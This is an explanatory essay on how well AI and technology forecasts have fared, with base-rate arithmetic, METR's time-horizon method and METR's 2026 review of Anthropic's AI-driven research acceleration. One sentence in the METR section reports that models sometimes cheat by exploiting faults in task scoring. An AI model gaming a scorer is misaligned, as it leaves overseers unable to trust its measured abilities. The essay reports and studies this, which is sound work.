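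### Forecasts that were too bold

Many people expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to be as large an advance as GPT-4 had been. It was a decent improvement on earlier models, but disappointment was widespread. Few people had written down a forecast precise enough to score, so it's hard to say how wrong expectations were.

A more specific disappointment in 2025 was that models' training in reasoning mostly didn't carry over to ordinary jobs such as booking a flight or organising an event. Companies had trained the models on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. According to 80,000 Hours, people hoped the skill would carry over, partly because earlier training in following instructions had done so well. Progress continued, although some observers concluded that it was stalling. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours,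 and six months later the best model's was around 12 hours.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that forecasts of imminent AGI are hype. His March 2026 article *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* called such projections "widely off the mark". He was right about the forecasts whose dates had already passed, but his own record is mixed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made the following year. Todd reports that Marcus called this prediction "pure fantasy". Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, describes a long series of cases in which people predicted that AI would never do something and it then did.

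Company heads have made some of the boldest statements. Todd's rule is that anything they say will happen in six months should be expected in six to 18. He doesn't list the statements he based the rule on, but a few well-known predictions by company heads have clear enough dates to test it.

| Statement | Time allowed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | AI writes most new code at several leading AI companies. Nobody has shown that it writes 90% of all code. |
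| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025: close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem | 12 to 18 months | OpenAI solved the same problem after about 20 months. |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 | 11 months | OpenAI announced one on time. |
| Elon Musk of xAI, April 2024: AGI by the end of 2025 | About 20 months | Not achieved. |

Amodei's forecast was wrong when its six months ended in September 2025, because AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code. He did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant code at companies like his own, he was early by perhaps a year, which is about what Todd's rule predicts. But a listener in March 2025 would reasonably have thought he meant programmers' code in general, and by that reading the forecast is still wrong after 21 months.

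Hassabis's forecast was much better. Murphy and colleagues report that panelists who expected fast progress often cited his statement as evidence, while a sceptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from anything serious on these problems. A solution came 15 months later, though from a rival of the company that had said one was close. Altman's forecast was accurate by OpenAI's own definition of an intern.

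Musk's forecast has failed so far. By early 2026 he had moved the date from 2025 to 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), an unsigned web page, and less than a month of 2026 remains. It is too early to judge the forecast by Todd's rule, because if 20 months can mean up to three times as long, Musk has until 2029.

The rule therefore fits the statements by Hassabis and Altman, and fits Amodei's on a generous reading. The support is modest because it comes from a handful of examples that people remember for being striking. Intelligibberish used a different set and concluded that executives are typically two to three years early, also without showing much of its method. The conclusion seems to depend more on which examples are chosen than on which rule is applied.

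Todd's rule may not hold for longer forecasts. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Altman announced along with the intern, was 29 months away at the time. Tripling that gives early 2033. Nobody has tested whether a new kind of machine is delayed by the same proportion as a six-month product plan, and the delays to driverless cars suggest that the proportion can be much larger.

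Company heads may also be more optimistic than academics for the same reason that AGI researchers were more optimistic than other forecasters in the older data. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people may choose between industry and academia based on their attitudes to AI.

### Output, jobs and the longer run

Cautious forecasters have done well on the economy. In 2025, none of the groups that Murphy and colleagues surveyed expected large job losses among manual or service workers by 2027 or 2030. The median expert expected white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Todd also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and he reports that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment.

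Predicting little change is often accurate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. Still, someone who had known in early 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem the next year might well have predicted more disruption to office work than has occurred. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they may also have overestimated how quickly a given ability would affect the economy, and these errors would partly cancel out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, similarly said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

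Revenue grew faster than even the enthusiasts expected, which doesn't fit Patel's remark. AI also assisted in slightly more work tasks at the end of 2025 than most forecasters had expected, 5.7% rather than 4%. But the enthusiasts were too bold about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did.

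Tests dominate the scorecards partly because they are easy to score. Results are available within days of a model's release, while changes in wages may take years to appear, and economists will argue about whether AI caused them. A scorecard made up mostly of tests will therefore favour people who expected fast progress, even if the effects they care about come late or never. Eighteen months is also a short period, and AI improved unusually fast throughout it. Anyone who habitually guesses high would have done well, as habitual low guessers did on driverless cars in the late 2010s.

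Short-term accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what a job requires.

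Company heads have mostly predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, so few of their forecasts can be scored yet. One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

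## How much should past failures count against today's claims?

Past failures are a good reason to expect most bold forecasts to miss their dates, but they are weak evidence about whether AGI is near. How much weight they deserve depends on how often technology forecasts fail in general, which we can't learn from famous examples. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that supporters of long-range forecasting usually list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by scoring whole collections of forecasts.

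### How technology forecasts usually turn out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The experts gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and very low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the list himself and got a similar result.

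Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this as their estimate of how many would come true and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

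Forecasts of what AI will be able to do seem to belong to computing, where forecasters have a good record. Forecasts that AI will soon cure most diseases or fill factories with robots also depend on fields where forecasters have a poor record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans of that period predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. Fewer than half of the predictions came true, but predictions of no change did no better than the rest, so it isn't safe to assume that things will stay the same either.

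Three later studies used larger or more recent samples. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) gives the original sample size as 310 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined what writers in the 1990s expected armies to have by 2020.

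| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Experts' average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast period, either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | Same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
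| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Between four and ten army scientists scored each from 0 to 1 | Average score 0.76 |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti were much more lenient: they gave partial credit, did not penalize early arrivals, and required only that a tested system exist somewhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. This probably explains much of the difference between their 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti still found the same pattern as Albright, with an average of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as vehicles and weapons.

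Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, 48% of the forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the 16% mostly reflects that study's accuracy.

Both studies also found that forecasts were too early about as often as too late. The old forecasts of human-level AI, which were nearly all too early, are therefore worse than typical technology forecasts. That is some reason to suspect a bias specific to AI, although forecasts of AI test results since 2020 have mostly underestimated progress.

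### Are futurists any good?

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to check predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored the unambiguous ones that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got 44% of 52 right, Clarke 47% of 277 and Heinlein 32% of 60. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb had to assign one. Karnofsky thinks the record is good enough that we should take today's more careful work on AI seriously.

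The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and many of the others made predictions too vague to score.

The two samples contain different people, but much of the disagreement is about how strictly to grade predictions. One of Kurzweil's admirers had cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions as evidence that he was 86% accurate, while Luu scored the same list at 7%. Luu also objects that Karnofsky counts "weakly true" predictions as true. Strict grading is fairer when someone claims to know what will happen by a given date, as people forecasting AGI for 2027 do. Partial credit seems reasonable for Karnofsky's narrower purpose of showing that thinking about the distant future isn't hopeless.

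Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their subject had better records, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. This would favour AI researchers' predictions over those of general futurists. However, Luu picked these examples from memory, and Wise found that expertise made little difference.

### Fusion power, and the opposite mistake

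Fusion power is the classic case of a technology whose expected arrival keeps being pushed back. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, which usually requires heating a gas to over 100 million degrees and holding it together. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. British scientists announced in January 1958 that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim a few months later. Clarke imagined in a 1960 prediction, quoted by Karnofsky, that factories would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps by 2000.

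Fusion researchers did make progress. They track the triple product, which is the density of the hot gas multiplied by its temperature and by how long it keeps its heat. This product rose roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

Then progress on this measure slowed greatly, largely because the next machine had to be enormous. The partners behind ITER, an international reactor in southern France, agreed in 2006 to build it and hoped to switch it on in 2016. They now plan to start research in 2034 and to use the full fuel mixture in 2039. A laser laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse in December 2022, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity,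 though the start-up Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028.

Lack of money explains some of the delay in fusion power. American planners estimated in 1976 that a demonstration fusion plant could be running by about 1990 with a very large budget, and that a flat budget might never produce one. Congress never provided the large budget, so nobody found out whether the 1990 date was achievable.

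Fusion research improved rapidly for three decades without leading to a product, which is a useful warning for anyone who relies on AI's measured progress. But a fusion reactor has no commercial use until it generates more electricity than it consumes, whereas AI models that can do only part of a job already have customers. AI companies can therefore use revenue from existing models to fund part of the development of new ones, which fusion laboratories could never do.

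Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split other atoms. Chemists in Berlin discovered how to split uranium in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942.

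Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, which used far more energy than they released. Like Hubert Dreyfus on AI in the 1960s, he mistook the limits of the known methods for the limits of what the field could achieve. His view also fit the historical record, since nobody had ever obtained useful power from an atom.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. It is usually a sensible place to start, but for AGI it depends heavily on which class one picks:

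- None of the dated predictions of human-level AI that have fallen due came true on time.
- About 35–45% of long-range technology forecasts succeed in several of the studies above.
- About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true.

The 0% is less informative than its apparent relevance suggests, because every invention has a record of complete failure until its first success. The powered aeroplane still had such a record in 1902. The 80% covers technologies such as satellite broadcasting, which were far better understood in 1967 than AGI is now. There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, so it is best to try several and see how much the answer changes.

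The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance of success, and at the start we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* years with *s* successes, the chance of success in the next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956, so after 70 years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

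For the next ten years, it is easiest to work out the chance of ten more failures:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Almost everything cancels because the bottom of each fraction matches the top of the next. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. That is low but well above zero, even though the calculation uses only seven decades of failure.

The rule is clearly too optimistic when there are no past failures to count. It then gives a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten, and those would have been its odds for AGI in 1956. Hardly anyone was that optimistic, even at that year's Dartmouth workshop on AI.

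Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, fixes this by letting the user choose the first-year chance. In a simple version of the model, if that chance is *p*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. The user also chooses when to start counting, what counts as one attempt, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate.

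Some evidence supports a low first-year chance. In an online discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, one commenter says that even in some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress, the average milestone took more than 50 years. These examples leave out all the projects that failed.

The table shows the chance of AGI in the next ten years for three possible starting dates. The first-year chance of 1 in 100 is only an illustration.

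| Counting starts | Years without success | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about what a computing machine could do | 183 | 5% | 3% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% | 6% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 40% | 8% |

Someone who thinks AGI became a realistic project only with deep learning has just 14 years of failure to count, so they get a much higher probability of success from Laplace's rule. The starting date matters much less if they assume a low chance of success in the first year, because a few dozen years of failure are then roughly what they would expect.

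The definition of an attempt can matter even more. A year of AI research in the 2020s involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s, so Davidson also considers counting research effort or computation instead of years. If the next ten years bring as much effort as the previous 70, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 50%, and the version that starts at 1 in 100 gives 29%.

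A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, calls the approach "useless" because there was never a clear first attempt to which one could give a probability. The objection is fair in that nobody should treat 12% or 6% as a measurement. But the exercise does show how little 70 years of failure can prove. Under most of these assumptions, the chance of AGI within ten years ranges from a few per cent to about half, before we look at any AI system.

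### What a confident claim is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the confident claims of AI companies should move this estimate. The answer depends on how much more often companies would make such claims if AGI were near than if it weren't. The inputs below are all illustrative.

By Laplace's rule, AGI would arrive within ten years in about 120 of 1,000 worlds like ours. Suppose that when AGI is near, AI companies confidently say so 95% of the time, and that when it isn't, they still say so 70% of the time because they need investors and staff. They would then make confident claims in 114 of the 120 worlds where AGI is near and in 616 of the 880 where it isn't. AGI would therefore be near in 114 of the 730 worlds with confident claims, or about 16%.

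The claims therefore raise the estimate only from 12% to 16%. Past false alarms are a good reason to set the second figure as high as 70%, which makes new claims weak evidence, but they don't show that AGI is far away. A confident claim would lower the estimate only if companies made such claims more often when AGI is far off than when it is close, and it's hard to see why they would.

Oddly, silence would be much more informative. If no AI company thought AGI was near, the estimate would fall from 12% to about 2%.

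Direct measurements can change the estimate much more than claims can. Suppose an independent organisation tests whether AI can complete a long, difficult piece of research, and that AI would pass 60% of the time if AGI were within ten years but only 10% of the time otherwise. A pass would raise the estimated probability of AGI within ten years from 16% to about 53%, while a failure would lower it to about 8%.

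These figures hold only if the test is good. If companies can train their models to pass it without making them generally more capable, the 10% might really be 30%, and a pass would raise the estimate only to 27%. Ten tests of the same skill also provide much less evidence than ten independent findings. Most of the serious disagreement about AI is over numbers like these.

A sceptic can also count the same failures twice by starting from 12% and then lowering it "because people have been wrong since the 1950s". The 12% already accounts for 70 years without AGI. Past wrong predictions can still be a reason to give today's forecasters less weight, which is a separate question.

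### How the cases compare

Some past failures resemble today's AI much more closely than others. The table compares the main cases by features that affect how quickly outsiders could find out that a promise was empty.

| Case | Deadline | Measurable progress | Independent measurement | Paying users | Who gains from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | Often 10–25 years | Good on games and proofs, poor elsewhere | Little, apart from funders' reviews | Very few before 1980 | Researchers who need grants |
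| Self-driving cars | Usually 2–8 years | Driverless miles and crash rates | Some, through regulators | Taxi passengers | Carmakers, start-ups, investors |
| Watson in medicine | Vague | Little in patient care | Auditors, who judged spending and not science | Hospitals | IBM |
| Cryonics | None for revival | Slow, in organs and tissue | Some, on preserved tissue | Hundreds, who can't check the result | Providers and hopeful customers |
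| Fusion | Often 20–30 years | Large until the late 1990s, then slower | Yes, of physical results | None for electricity | Laboratories, start-ups, investors |
| AI in 2026 | Often 1–5 years | Fast on most tests | Yes, by groups such as METR and Epoch AI | Very many | AI companies, investors, some campaigners |

AI in 2026 resembles the other cases most closely in the last column. AI companies benefit when people believe in AGI, just as IBM benefited when people believed in Watson. People who warn about AI's dangers also get more attention and funding if AGI seems close, though most of them have much less money at stake.

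The differences are in the middle columns. Early AI researchers had a few striking programs, but nobody had broad tests to show how narrow those programs were. Hospitals bought Watson before they could tell whether it worked. Today's AI is progressing fast, and it has outside testers and many customers who can judge the results for themselves. None of the older cases had all three when its boldest promises were made public. This makes it unlikely that today's AI is empty hype in the way some earlier products were, but it is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

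Self-driving cars are probably the best comparison, since they also improved measurably and eventually carried paying passengers. Their developers correctly predicted where the technology was heading but were off by years on when it would arrive.

### Brooks on trusting exponentials

Rodney Brooks (2017) offers more specific reasons to doubt bold AI forecasts. In an essay on seven common mistakes, he argues that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run, treat future AI as magic without limits, and forget how slowly industry replaces its equipment. He regularly saw factory PCs still running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990. He also warns that people who see a machine do one task assume it has all the abilities of a person who can do that task. For example, the image-labelling programs of 2017 could recognise a photo of people playing Frisbee without having the related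 knowledge a person would have, such as that nobody can eat a Frisbee.

The most important mistake for today's forecasts is what Brooks calls "exponentialism", the belief that any exponential growth will continue. He gives three reasons it may not: the process can reach a physical limit, customers can stop wanting more, or the growth may never have been exponential.

His best example is the iPod. The storage on a $400 model doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. If that had continued, a $400 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone of that year had 256. The doubling stopped because people could already carry all their music and had no reason to pay for more space, not because the technology had reached its limit.

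There are many similar cases among Luu's futurists. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so he was extrapolating from an exaggerated trend.

The studies of forecasts provide the best reply to Brooks. If extending trends were generally a mistake, forecasts based on numerical trends should have done badly, but Fye and Mullins both found that they did better than expert judgement, which is usually the realistic alternative. Albright also credits steady trends for the success of the computing forecasts.

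Some of Brooks's evidence has also aged badly. In 2017 he argued that AI was very far from improving itself because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. AI now writes most of the new code at several leading AI companies. He also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", with no law predicting when another would come, but AI has kept improving quickly in the nine years since. His warning about slow deployment has held up much better, as the history of driverless cars shows.

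Brooks is right that a curve alone is not enough to show that a trend will continue. Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965 when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years, and the growth lasted about fifty, though the doubling gradually slowed. Brooks had five data points for the iPod's storage, and that trend stopped almost at once. Nobody could have told from the number of data points which trend would last. Asking what was driving each one would have helped more. Chipmakers could keep shrinking their components and customers kept wanting faster computers, but iPod owners had a limited number of songs to store.

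AI's growth depends on whether companies can keep paying for more computing power, whether researchers keep finding better methods, and whether customers want what the next models can do. That growth could end for lack of demand, as the iPod's did, or slow because the next machine costs too much, as fusion's did. Exponential growth always ends eventually, but we can't infer from that whether AI's will end before or after AI can do the work of the best human researchers.

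## How fast is AI improving, and is it speeding up its own development?

AI is improving quickly, and its progress probably sped up during the past year. The best models can complete software tasks that take people many hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company's progress had about doubled in speed, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That conclusion matters more than any test score if it is right, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it.

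### How METR measures a time horizon

METR compares AI models with skilled people it has timed on the same tasks. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of people's times on successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. An ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because slow attempts raise it more.

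After an AI model has attempted the tasks, reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and correct the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. In its simplest form, the curve is:

odds of success = (*H*/*t*)ᵇ

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance.

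Suppose *H* is eight hours and *b* is 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. The model then has odds of 2 to 1 on a four-hour task (67%), 4 to 1 on a two-hour task (80%) and 1 to 2 on a 16-hour task (33%). On the same curve, its 80% horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% figure is therefore more useful than the 50% figure in the headlines to someone who needs reliable work.

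### The trend since 2019

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a programmer four minutes. By December 2024, the task length had risen to 40 minutes with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

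When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it calculated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over a year. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, or about tenfold growth.

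| Doubling time | Growth in one year | An 8-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 29 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 55 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 81 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 137 hours |

After a year, the slowest of these trends gives less than one 40-hour working week and the fastest gives more than three.

Growth since 2023 has almost certainly been faster than the average since 2019, because METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, below the longer-term average of 196. The exact rate is less certain because it depends on the tasks METR uses. METR estimated 165 days for the same period with its old tasks, so changing the tasks alone made progress look considerably faster. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability, including METR's, and found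 strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

### Why the longest tasks are poorly measured

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. The January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Timing more would be expensive, since three attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 120 hours of professional work, and some of the attempts would fail.

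This is why the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. David Rein of METR told people not to take the figure too literally: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Newer models are better, so their horizons are even harder to measure.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

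The difference makes sense, because a consistent error cancels out of a growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is twice METR's estimate, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with difficulty would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

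Witkin is much harsher in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a tiny, biased sample, so we learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The complaint about the sample is a good reason to distrust any particular horizon, but the reanalysis suggests that the sample has little effect on the trend. The complaint about the tasks is more serious, because METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work.

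### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Time horizons describe publicly available models and don't explain why progress is fast. To find out whether AI is speeding up its own development, METR had to look inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's test scores, computing use, headcount and records of AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

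The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
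| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making roughly two years of progress in one. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals after an unusually slow period, or its models being less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its acceleration is weak evidence of how fast the most advanced AI is improving.

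Three models that Anthropic had not released strengthen the case, because they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic finished training the three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Before METR added them, Anthropic's own published estimate was 1.7.

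METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has gone from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate.

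Some of METR's reasons are public. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours notes that the acceleration began around the time Anthropic's Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubted they could explain why it lasted. Anthropic reports that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. But the employees METR interviewed said AI still helped mainly as an assistant.

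METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms. It found no major obstacle but wasn't confident of this, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. In its summary, METR says the overall estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate might also be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further.

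### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In response, METR could only disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them.

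The reasoning behind the 80% guess and the analysis of bottlenecks are mostly missing. Outsiders can examine the rise in test scores, at least for public models, but they have to trust METR on what caused it and how long it might continue. Even METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret some of what they saw.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason, but it would equally justify redacting evidence that weakened the case. The better reason to take the conclusions seriously is that METR depends on donations and has a reputation to lose, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

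Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring. Its safety policy commits it to stronger security and monitoring once AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. When METR analysed Anthropic's private data, it got 1.97, according to Rodriguez, so the statement was only narrowly true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, a judgement based partly on what it expected from future models.

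### Could something else explain the jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a simpler explanation for part of the rise. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the test scores, but she also cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving evidence that readers can't see more weight than the published scores.

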